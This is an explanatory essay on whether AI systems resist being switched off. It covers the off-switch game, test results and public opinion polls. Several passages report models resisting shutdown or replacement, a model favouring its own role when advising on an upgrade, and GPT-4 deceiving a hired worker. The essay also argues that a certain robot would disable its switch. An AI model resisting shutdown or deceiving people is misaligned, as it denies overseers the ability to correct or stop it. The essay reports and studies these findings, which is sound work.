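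Russell's "more or less" allows for exceptions, and Conitzer's paper builds on one. It considers giving a system the main goal of being shut down and a useful job as a secondary goal. If the system became powerful enough to escape its limits, it would use that power to switch itself off. Conitzer lists many ways the plan could go wrong, but it illustrates how the same reasoning can lead a system to seek shutdown.

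*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects from the opposite direction. It argues that a chess program searches only among chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside them, so it could never come up with a plan to guard its plug. That is a good answer to Omohundro's example if the robot is an ordinary chess program. It is less convincing for an AI agent that can operate a computer, because the agent can also act on the computer's own settings.

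### Why an unsure machine might accept the switch

In the examples so far, the system knows exactly what its task is worth. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, instead models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

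Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot estimates its plan has a 60% chance of doing the person 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for a person who always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot gains by leaving the switch alone because it learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good. It would learn nothing about the plan from a power cut caused by lightning, so it would not have this reason to accept one.

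The argument weakens if the person makes mistakes. With these numbers, if the person judged correctly 60% of the time, waiting would be worth 2, the same as acting at once. If the robot were 95% sure of its plan and the person were right 90% of the time, waiting would be worth 8.5 and acting 9. A robot that is completely certain has a reason to disable the switch unless the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

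Later papers have kept both parts of this result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the robot cannot always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people judge imperfectly, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want, though uncertainty does not guarantee a safe choice. The game also describes a machine successfully built to serve people's interests. It gives designers something to aim for and shows that a goal-directed system need not always resist being switched off.

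### "It wants to live"

Some prominent people have used the creature picture to describe the tests. In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, told an audience in London about a chatbot that had tried to avoid replacement, and said that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". The Week's *AI models may be developing a 'survival drive'* said that some chatbots were "learning to fight for their survival".

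People who think this way expect resistance, and are right to take reports of it seriously. They can also cite evidence that the threat of deletion matters. Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, and Zhang and colleagues found less when the agent faced only restrictions. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour in language models to a "self-preservation characteristic", which it compares to a human personality trait.

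Other results don't fit this picture well. Gemini complied every time it was told that a newer model would replace it, as long as its instructions were clear. In one situation studied by Zhang and colleagues, a person asked a coding agent to remove itself and its memory, and the agent showed self-preservation in 10% of trials. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, it did so in 54%. In another situation, agents opposed a cost cut at least as often when it would remove ordinary software as when it would remove the agents themselves.

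In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for self-interest in models' advice instead of their actions. They gave 23 models performance figures for an old AI system and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to upgrade. Each model answered once as the old system and once as the replacement. Most models favoured whichever system they were playing in over 40% of cases, inventing drawbacks to switching in one role and dismissing them in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%. This pattern may reflect self-interest, or the models may simply have been playing the parts they were given, as a lawyer would when arguing for each side in turn.

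The word "self-preservation" adds to the confusion because most people know it from talk about animals and humans. Migliarini and colleagues use "self" for the system's role in a given situation, without implying consciousness, and Zhang and colleagues say the incentive comes from the objective, not from a survival instinct. In December 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in an interview, reported by Landymore in *Drive to Survive*, that advanced models "already show signs of self-preservation". He may have meant the behaviour, but many readers probably took him to mean that the models wish to live. Bengio was arguing against legal rights for AI, which he said could stop people from shutting it down.

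Hinton has moved from one picture to another. In London he said that chatbots "want to survive like we do". When a journalist later asked him whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct, he gave the goal-based argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Both statements imply similar behaviour, but the second does not depend on AI having feelings.

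### The sceptics' case

The journalist's essay in Quanta Magazine, *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), rejects both versions. It argues that stories about AI's will to survive reveal more about people than about language models, and it begins by checking two of them against the records. Harari had told television audiences that GPT-4 tricked a worker into helping it pass a test meant to keep out robots. He left out that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a false name and stepped in when it lost track. The essay traces Hinton's story to a test in which researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. Hinton said he had relied on a document from Anthropic. The essay suggests that AI companies publish such accounts because making a product sound frightening also makes it sound powerful.

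This criticism seriously weakens Hinton's example, since a model ordered to let nothing stop it was arguably following instructions when it resisted. It weakens Palisade's results less, because some of those models were explicitly ordered to allow the shutdown.

The second part of the case is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who lie, plead and fight to stay alive, so a model placed in a story about its own shutdown may respond as those characters would. The essay compares chatbots to improvising actors who go along with whatever scene they are given. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *Quanta* that people credit chatbots with a survival instinct because they use language so well. People don't imagine that Sora, which generates videos, worries about being shut off before it finishes one.

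People may also be describing something they already fear. Mitchell cited the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who asked what sort of entity really pursues a single goal at any cost and answered that large corporations do. On this view, the idea of a machine that will do anything to stop people from turning it off describes capitalism.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo offered a deeper reason for doubt, which is that a chatbot has no stake in surviving. A living cell must keep rebuilding itself or fall apart, so things in its surroundings are good or bad for it. Nothing a chatbot says helps keep it in existence. Di Paolo thinks a machine that truly cared about its existence would put that ahead of its users' goals, and might refuse work to avoid overheating. This is a strong objection to the creature picture, but the goal-based argument doesn't require that the machine care about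 itself, only that stopping would interfere with its task.

Mitchell attacked the goal-based argument. A person sent to fetch coffee does not try to gather the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them, so she sees no reason to assume that intelligence works that way. The earlier sum is consistent with this example, because a cup of coffee is worth little to most people and the penalties for extreme measures are large, but it doesn't determine what values an AI system will have.

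Thorstad likewise argues that even if staying switched on would help with one goal, a system may have others, such as respecting people's wishes, and the argument does not establish how much each one matters. Thorstad's dog, for example, would like to eat what he finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. For resistance to lead to catastrophe, a system would also have to resist even when people urgently warned it that carrying on would lead to disaster, although a disaster would ruin many of the goals it might have. Thorstad considers Palisade's experiment weak evidence for that, since it involved a single task with no serious harm at stake, and most of the models showed little resistance.

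The wider literature on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, often takes such steps for granted. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed the assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. It found bold claims with little support, frequent comparisons that cast humans and machines as rivals, and little attention to the companies and infrastructure AI depends on. Many of the papers defined an AI beyond human control by its mental states, such as consciousness or sentience. One predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality".

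The review shows that academics, as well as headline writers, often picture AI as a creature, and that some experts' warnings depend on this picture. But Bareis and colleagues collected their papers in September 2024, before the shutdown tests of 2025, and left out the books and blog posts that they say dominate the debate. Their criticism applies to papers that assume a conscious machine, so an argument that assumes only that a machine has a task and might be interrupted has to be judged separately.

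Some sceptics still think the behaviour could do harm. Mitchell worries about fake information and misplaced trust, and she thinks there is a lot of "magical thinking" about what AI can do. But she also told *Quanta* that if people let these systems act freely with access to their bank accounts, the effects could be catastrophic even if the systems were only playing a role.

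## Polls on the off switch: what people believe and what they want

In one survey in autumn 2025, fewer than half of American adults said AI could already act to avoid being shut down. In another the following June, 86% of likely voters said the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People can expect a machine to resist being shut down and also want a way to stop it without contradicting themselves.

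The earlier survey is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the research firm Bryson Gillette, which the Future of Life Institute published. It asked 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would gain it within a given number of years, or would never have it. People could also say they were not sure. The firm marked the answers against a key. Many people correctly said that AI can translate and recommend films, and that it cannot feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half gave the right answer on whether AI can deceive people, and fewer did on whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

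The correct answer to the shutdown question was that AI can already resist being shut down, as the shutdown tests had shown. Respondents who expected this within two or three years were presumably marked wrong, along with those who answered "never", so the result does not mean that most Americans thought an AI system would never resist.

The later figure comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". Only 6% disagreed, and 9% were not sure. Agreement was 88% among Democrats, 83% among Republicans and 74% among voters under 35.

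If more than half of a population does not say that AI can already act against a shutdown, and 86% of the same population wants an off switch, then at least 36% must be in both groups. The polls sampled different populations, adults in one and likely voters in the other, eight months apart. But opinion would have had to change a great deal in that time for the overlap to disappear.

### Why people want a switch anyway

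Escalators have emergency stop buttons in case something like a scarf gets caught, and nobody expects an escalator to resist being stopped. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool sees its off switch the same way, as a product feature that guards against faults and careless use. On this view, the manufacturer only has to install the switch.

Someone who pictures AI as an agent may agree with the same statement but mean something more demanding, because they see the switch as a safeguard that could fail. For them, "guaranteed" is the hardest part of the statement to satisfy. People who hold the other pictures can agree too. Someone who sees AI as an assistant expects to be able to stop it, as an employer can send an assistant home. Someone who sees it as a creature might want a switch out of fear, or hesitate to use one out of pity.

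People also want control over AI for reasons unrelated to resistance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults in which fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as loans, parole or hiring without human supervision. A person who wants a human to decide on parole is probably thinking about fairness and responsibility.

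The off-switch statement also named no mechanism, as the AI Policy Institute acknowledges. The institute distinguishes three places where people could exercise control. They could restrict access to the specialised hardware that advanced systems need. They could withdraw access to a running model or limit what it can do. Or they could cut the power, the network connection or physical access at the data centre. The answers therefore don't show whether a voter imagined a plug in a wall or a licensing scheme for computer chips.

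The surrounding questions may have pushed people towards the more worrying interpretation. In the AI Policy Institute's published questionnaire, *AI Toplines* (2026), the off-switch statement follows one that begins by asserting "a serious risk of losing control" of AI. The next statement is about building systems smarter than humans only once companies can show that they control them. Respondents who answered in that order had just read two reasons to think a switch might be needed urgently.

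An earlier poll mentioned resistance, but its wording makes the answers hard to interpret. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), pollsters asked 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 to rate a series of principles, including one that people must not design AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. 76% agreed, 6% disagreed and 18% were not sure. Anyone alarmed by the weapons had reason to agree, whatever they thought about shutdown. The principle also concerns what people design, so someone could support it while assuming that AI resists shutdown only if an engineer makes it do so, but the behaviour in the 2025 tests worried researchers partly because nobody had set out to build it.

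### "Only what humans tell them to do"

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, comes closer to measuring whether people see AI as a tool. In October 2025, the researchers asked 2,519 adults whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Before answering, respondents had read a description that called generative AI "a tool", which may have raised agreement. They had also read that some AI technologies can work without human supervision, which may have lowered it.

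Agreeing with this statement fits both the tool and assistant pictures, because both assume that the system acts on instructions. This belief also gives people little reason to expect the system to resist shutdown, although the model in Hinton's story was arguably following orders when it resisted.

About 65% of the same respondents agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the tool picture, because people do not usually hold tools responsible for anything. The two percentages add up to about 107%, so at least about 7% of the sample agreed with both statements. Some of these people may have meant that the company behind the system should be held responsible, and others may have switched from one picture of AI to another between questions.

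### Tested knowledge and claimed knowledge

Bryson Gillette sorted people into three groups by their scores on the 16 abilities. Before answering questions on superhuman AI, respondents read a description of systems that far exceed the best human performance at almost every mental task. The table compares the groups' answers.

| Correct answers | Share of sample | "Impossible to control" is a good reason not to build superhuman AI | Significant harm to humanity is very likely without proper safeguards | Superhuman AI should wait until it is safe and controllable, or never be built |
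|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–16 (high) | 24% | 77% | 67% | 72% |
| 8–11 (moderate) | 61% | 66% | 52% | 64% |
| 0–7 (low) | 15% | 52% | 30% | 49% |

On the question about control, respondents judged whether loss of control would be a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Someone could say yes while thinking it would never happen, so the answers are not predictions. The question about harm is closer to a belief about the future, and its gap between high and low scorers is wider, at 37 percentage points compared with 25 for control.

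High scorers were also keener on some of AI's benefits. Among them, 91% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, compared with 68% of low scorers.

People who used AI often, worked in technology or called themselves experts answered more like the low scorers than the high scorers on who should govern AI and how strictly. They supported regulation but were more open to a role for technology companies. For instance, 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development, the same share as among low scorers, and 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge did so. Bryson Gillette reported the answers about control by test score but not by how much people used AI, so frequent users may or may not share the low scorers' views on control.

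People who use AI daily don't seem to understand it much better than adults in general. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

People may also understate what they know, which would complicate the comparison further. Among Bryson Gillette's high scorers, 45% described their own knowledge as basic. Of the people who opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, 58% said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding. Caution was therefore common both among people who did well on the test and among people who claimed to know little, and the two groups overlapped.

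Other polls are less consistent about self-described experts. MarketingProfs reported a late 2024 YouGov poll in which 36% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In a later YouGov survey, about technology in general, 43% of people who had worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end humanity, close to the 41% of all adults. Optimism goes fairly consistently with using AI chatbots, but not with claiming expertise. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults.

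### Does knowledge cause the concern?

People may become more worried as they learn what AI can do, which is the simplest explanation of the table. Worry could also lead people to read more about AI. In the high-scoring group, 59% often thought about its long-term effects. The survey cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations, because Bryson Gillette questioned everyone only once and did not change what they knew.

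The groups also differed in age and education. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older and 53% had been to college, while 78% of the low scorers had not. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Age could therefore account for part of the gap between high and low scorers. This explanation is uncertain, though, because Eom and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they asked about risks to society. In their survey, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 chose one of the two highest levels of risk, compared with 44% of those 65 and over.

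The test gave points for knowing about AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown, and reading about such behavior might also make someone see loss of control as a reason not to build more powerful systems. So part of the link between knowledge and concern is built into the test, but probably not all of it, since someone who missed both of those items and got everything else right would still score 14 and count as highly knowledgeable. But someone with 11 correct answers needed only one of those items to move up a group.

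The answer key also treats a disputed matter as settled. Someone who followed the argument over the 2025 tests might accept that models interfered with a shutdown but blame unclear instructions. Whether that person should say AI can "take actions to prevent" its own shutdown depends on how much intention they think the phrase implies. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have come from people who knew the evidence but described it differently.

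Careless answers could produce a similar pattern even if knowledge had no effect on people's views. People who click through a survey without reading will do badly on a test, and their opinions will look less definite because they are partly random. That would explain why low scorers were both less enthusiastic about curing diseases and less worried about losing control.

The sponsors have their own positions on AI. The Future of Life Institute works to steer technology away from large-scale risks, and in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) it called the results a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders. A sponsor with a position can still run an honest poll, but it chooses what people read before they answer and which results to emphasize. The AI Policy Institute says it asked most of its policy questions as choices and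 presented each option with the strongest objection to it, but its most prominent result, the 86%, came from a statement with no objection attached.

The institute also points out that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar answers. That is reassuring about its samples, which are volunteers from online panels, but it doesn't test the wording, because YouGov used the same wording.

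### The pull of agreement

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, especially if they have not thought much about the subject. Researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias. It matters most when a poll offers a single statement and no alternative, as the off-switch question did.

A Yahoo/YouGov survey (2025) shows how hard it can be to tell from polls what people believe about controlling AI. In October 2025, the pollsters asked 1,770 adults how likely various predictions were to come true. While 63% thought it likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore", 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". At least 24% must therefore have called both likely.

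The two predictions do not flatly contradict each other, since people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, such as a dog. But in the control prediction, people lose control because of AI's intellect, so it is odd to find both likely. Two further predictions, that AI would match humans at any intellectual task and that it would help to solve problems such as cancer, got 64% and 60%. The four forecasts are very different, yet their results are all within four points of each other, so some people are probably answering "somewhat likely" out of habit or politeness. The list had no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion had to choose a side.

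Bryson Gillette's results contain a similar oddity. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so at least a few of them must have supported both.

One way to reduce the problem is to make people choose between two positions. The table compares agree-or-disagree questions with questions that offer such a choice. The February figures are from the Future of Life Institute and the June figures are from the AI Policy Institute.

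| Question | Format | For control | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch (June 2026) | Agree or disagree | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| Operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly (February 2026) | Agree or disagree | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| Human control with a dependable off switch, or more independence for AI (February 2026) | Choice | 77% | 11% | 12% |
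| Required safeguards, or no regulation of AI systems (June 2026) | Choice | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support is somewhat lower when people see an alternative, but the questions also differ in content, so the gap is not a measure of agreement bias alone. The February choice, for example, combined the off switch with honesty from AI builders and set both against the argument that mandatory oversight slows progress. Even after reading that argument, people preferred human control by seven to one, a margin that agreement bias cannot explain. In October 2026, after that summer's security incidents, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reported that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

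The polls are much better evidence of what Americans want than of what they expect an AI system to do. Pollsters could learn more about those expectations by asking which of three outcomes people expect: the system would stop when told, it would try to keep running but people could stop it anyway, or people might be unable to stop it. Someone who pictures AI as a tool could then choose the first outcome and still want an off switch.

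## Why some people reject the extinction warning, in their own words

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders, including Hinton and Bengio, signed it. At the start of June, Rethink Priorities, an American think tank, asked 2,407 adults whether they agreed with it, and estimated that 59% of the US population agreed and 26% disagreed.

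Many of those who agreed with the warning cannot have been very frightened. In the same poll, an estimated 68% of adults worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all, and the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1%. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because people can reject the warning for reasons unrelated to how they picture AI.

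Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey about those reasons. The researchers showed the same sentence to 1,101 new participants recruited through Prolific and asked them to explain briefly why they agreed or disagreed. They analysed the answers of the 342 who disagreed. This group was young, with a median age of 30, and the researchers did not weight the sample to match the population, so the shares below are only a rough guide to American opinion in 2023.

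One researcher labelled each answer with the themes it contained, and a second reviewed and recoded the answers. An answer could have several themes. The researchers counted only what people had written, so "AI is nothing to worry about" would not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction, even if the writer believed it couldn't.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Does it rest on the tool picture? |
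|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | No |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Sometimes, but many people gave no further reason |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Sometimes, and only for today's AI |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | Mostly |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | No |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | Partly |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | No |
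| AI has no body | 0.6% | No |

Rethink Priorities did not sort the reasons by picture, so the last column is an interpretation.

### Nearer and bigger dangers

The most common objection was that other threats are more serious than AI. One person wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad", and others named climate change, which the warning does not mention. Someone could believe that an AI system would resist being shut down and still think that climate change will do more damage sooner. A new metaphor for AI would not change that person's mind, but evidence about how soon AI might become dangerous could.

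In the younger half of the group, 43.3% said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Rethink Priorities suggests that this is because younger people cared more about climate change and other progressive causes, but it found the gap while exploring the data and says that a larger study should check it. Another result also points to doubts among the young. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the extinction warning in 2024, compared with 70% of US voters in July 2023.

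Many people who raised this objection also said that AI was not dangerous yet. One wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". Another recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. Some seemed to see current AI as a tool. One of them said it was "just taking information and rewriting it" but might become a concern in a few years. They were describing the AI of 2023, so the survey cannot show what they would say about today's systems.

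Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people concluded from "AI cannot do this now" that "we need not worry about it now". That conclusion also requires believing that there will be enough warning and people could fix the problem quickly once it appeared.

### "It will only do as programed"

The tool picture is clearest among the 8.8%, about 30 people, who said that AI would stay under human control. "AI will always rely on humans," one wrote. Another said that people program AI, so "It will only do as programed." But language models learn much of their behaviour from examples, and no one programmed the resistance seen in the 2025 shutdown tests.

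A few answers in this group do not fit the tool picture. One person called AI "an help created and programmed by humans", which is closer to the assistant picture. Others expected regulation or careful design to keep AI safe, so they may think AI would be dangerous without it.

Another respondent argued from experience that companies obviously control exactly what their AI does, because most of them have managed to filter out illegal or sexual content. But a company can block some kinds of output without controlling everything its system does, and the filtering example has since become less convincing. In spring 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) asked people about an incident in which xAI's Grok had produced and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

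Only one of the ten published answers about control mentions switching anything off. Its writer admitted not fully understanding AI and wondered "why the computer running the supposed dangerous AI cannot just be shut off". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) answers almost the same question. It says that a catastrophe might happen too fast, that society might depend on AI to run things like energy grids, that loyal users might oppose a shutdown, and that criminals might control the system. It adds that more powerful and autonomous AI systems might develop a drive for self-preservation. Only this last possibility requires the system to resist being shut down. A person could accept the points about dependence, loyal users and criminals and still think of AI as a tool.

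Some experts also reason as these respondents did, so the tool picture does not come only from knowing little about the technology. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". This opinion was closely related to others, including the view that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. AI safety researchers rejected the claim about turning AI off much more firmly than academics and engineers did.

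The 8.8% is also a poor estimate of how many people believe that AI will remain controllable. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) asked Americans directly, and 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". People who explain themselves in a sentence or two mention whatever comes to mind first and leave out beliefs that seem too obvious to state. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may have come up with their reasons after rejecting the warning, and that answering their stated objection may not change their minds.

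### Without feelings, or without autonomy

Seventeen people, about 5% of the group, said that AI could not cause harm because it lacked sentience, intelligence or autonomy. Rethink Priorities counted these answers together, but the three reasons have different implications for shutdown.

Most of the published examples concern feelings or consciousness. One person didn't think that "AI can have consciousness". Another thought it unlikely that AI systems would have "a reason to take over because they don't experience actual emotion". Both mistakenly inferred how AI would behave from whether it can feel. They had good grounds for rejecting the picture of AI as a creature, but they then treated the tool picture as the only alternative.

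The objection that AI lacks autonomy is more relevant to shutdown, because a system that cannot choose its own steps cannot choose one that blocks a shutdown. One respondent wrote that "AI is nowhere near powerful enough to be free-thinking enough to be dangerous". A similar answer, that AI is "not intelligent enough to actually make its own decisions", appeared among those who said AI was not a threat yet, so the 5% leaves out some doubts about autonomy.

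In 2023 this was a fair description of the chatbots most people knew. It fits newer AI agents less well, including those that Zhang and colleagues found acting against their own shutdown or replacement.

Many other people connect feelings with danger. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public whether they agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. The average answer was 0.76 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). People who believe this may be reassured to hear that an AI system feels nothing, although a less dangerous system can still be dangerous.

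Two people objected that AI has no body, and one of them asked how it could cause extinction without one. A body matters little for shutdown, because a program doesn't need one to interfere with a software command.

### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

The person who brought up Siri was judging a warning about human extinction with a phone's voice assistant in mind. A later study shows how much such examples may matter. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults on 30 October 2025 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured.

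Most people had thought of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had imagined futuristic AI they had never used. But the sharpest division was between people who had considered only AI's effects on individuals, often through their own use of it, and the 36% who had also considered its effects on society.

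| What people considered | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Effects on society as well | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The study cannot establish that, because nobody assigned people a topic to think about. Someone who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up job losses or surveillance. People also described what they had pictured only after giving their answers, so some may have chosen an explanation to fit.

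Still, the division helps to explain how someone can dismiss the extinction warning without having thought much about it. A person who finds AI useful for drafting emails has good evidence about that task, but may also use it to judge whether AI threatens humanity's future. People may make the same mistake about shutdown if they assume that any AI would be as easy to turn off as a fitness tracker is to take off. The study included no questions about extinction or shutdown, so we can't tell from it how often people reason this way about either.

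### The tool as a demand

In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to question 1,184 Americans. The interviewer asked what they would say if they met the leaders of the biggest AI companies, then asked up to 12 follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants had volunteered to chat with an AI, so the sample probably left out people who avoid the technology, and YouGov says the sample does not represent the country.

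The most common subject was everyday usefulness, which 63% mentioned. One in five raised long-term existential risk. In YouGov's matching study of 1,263 people in the United Kingdom, 26% raised catastrophic risk. Both risk categories also included AI as a weapon and other large-scale harms, so these figures don't show how many people expected AI to escape human control. In both countries, people who raised these risks came back to them about six times on average. This might show how much the risks mattered to them, or the interviewer may have led them back to the subject by building on their earlier answers.

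In the 2023 answers that Rethink Priorities published, respondents described AI as a tool to explain why it was safe. None argued, as several participants did, that AI should be kept as a tool. A man in the American interviews said that "Keeping AI as a tool helps ensure humans stay in control of outcomes". He thought AI could stop being a tool and that companies had to prevent this. Another American wanted to set how autonomous his AI was, so that he could choose when it should make suggestions and when it should act. A British woman said AI "needs to be presented and treated as a machine, not as a person", because she thought human-like designs led people to trust it too much.

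When people say that AI "is just a tool", they may be predicting what it will do or saying what they think it ought to be. Someone who means that AI ought to be a tool may readily believe a report that a system interfered with its own shutdown, and may be angry about it.

For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask 80,508 users of its chatbot, Claude, about their hopes and fears in December 2025. Only 6.7% raised existential risk, a category that included AI becoming uncontrollable. About 11% expressed no concern, and they tended to call AI a neutral tool, like electricity or the internet, or to trust that people would adapt to any problems. Electricity is a less reassuring comparison than it sounds, because a country can hardly turn off its power grid.

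### Talking about turning AI off

No interview study appears to have had lay people talk through what would happen if somebody tried to turn an AI system off. Survey researchers have asked about it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, includes the statement that humans may no longer be able to turn off AI systems once they are advanced enough. When the respondent wondered about shutting off the computer, an interviewer could have asked who would do it and how they would know it was time.

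The closest evidence comes from *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), in which participants tried to get things done with AI agents and discussed the difficulties they had. One said, "I'd like a pause button if it's going off the rails," and another wanted a stop button to limit how long the agent worked on each request. Both were asking for a missing control, and neither comment suggests any doubt that it would work.

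People may also mean something much larger by "shut down". *Even as anxieties grow under Trump* (Lopez, 2026) describes two focus groups with 12 swing voters in North Carolina. One voter, Steve M., said he would ideally like to see the technology "shut down". He thought this was unlikely because society would be unwilling to give AI up, so he hoped world leaders would regulate it together. He worried about jobs and about students who no longer think for themselves, and he did not mention a machine resisting.

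Other focus groups that summer discussed an off switch more directly. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. One of the policies would require companies to have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

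## Teaching people that AI is a computer process: the FrameWorks studies

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit think tank, advises campaigners to tell the public that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data and that it isn't conscious. When its researchers told people this, some who had expected AI to take over human society seemed reassured. FrameWorks counts that as a success because it wants people to think about how AI can worsen discrimination. But the message may leave people unprepared for news that an AI system has resisted a shutdown.

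The project began because campaigners were struggling to get their message across. FrameWorks's chief executive said in an interview that the MacArthur Foundation, an American funder, had commissioned the research to help groups working on subjects such as facial recognition and unfair algorithms (Response-ability.tech, *Nat Kendall-Taylor*, 2021). FrameWorks therefore focused on predictive algorithms, which use past data to estimate what will happen, and their use in policing, child welfare and health care.

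### Spoons, hammers and robots taking over

In October 2020, the FrameWorks Institute interviewed 25 Americans over Zoom for about two hours each. Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues report in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021) that participants thought of Fitbits and Amazon's Alexa more readily than robots taking over the world. Participants tended to use "AI" for any impressive new technology. They thought of smart devices as personal assistants and compared computers and phones to spoons and hammers.

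These comparisons fit the tool and assistant pictures. People concluded from them that technology was objective and its makers meant well, so they blamed AI's harms on glitches or misuse. FrameWorks wanted to change this view. It implies that a program must be fair if it predicts crime from accurate arrest records. Conklin and colleagues point out that accurate records can still reflect unfair policing. If officers have made more arrests in Black neighbourhoods because they patrol them more heavily, the program will send even more officers there.

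Participants could also imagine AI replacing people, or even ruling them, because they assumed that technology always improves and so robots would eventually surpass humans. They were more sceptical when they thought of intelligence as creativity and feeling. One participant found the idea of robots caring for children or sick patients as unrealistic as "a dress made of water".

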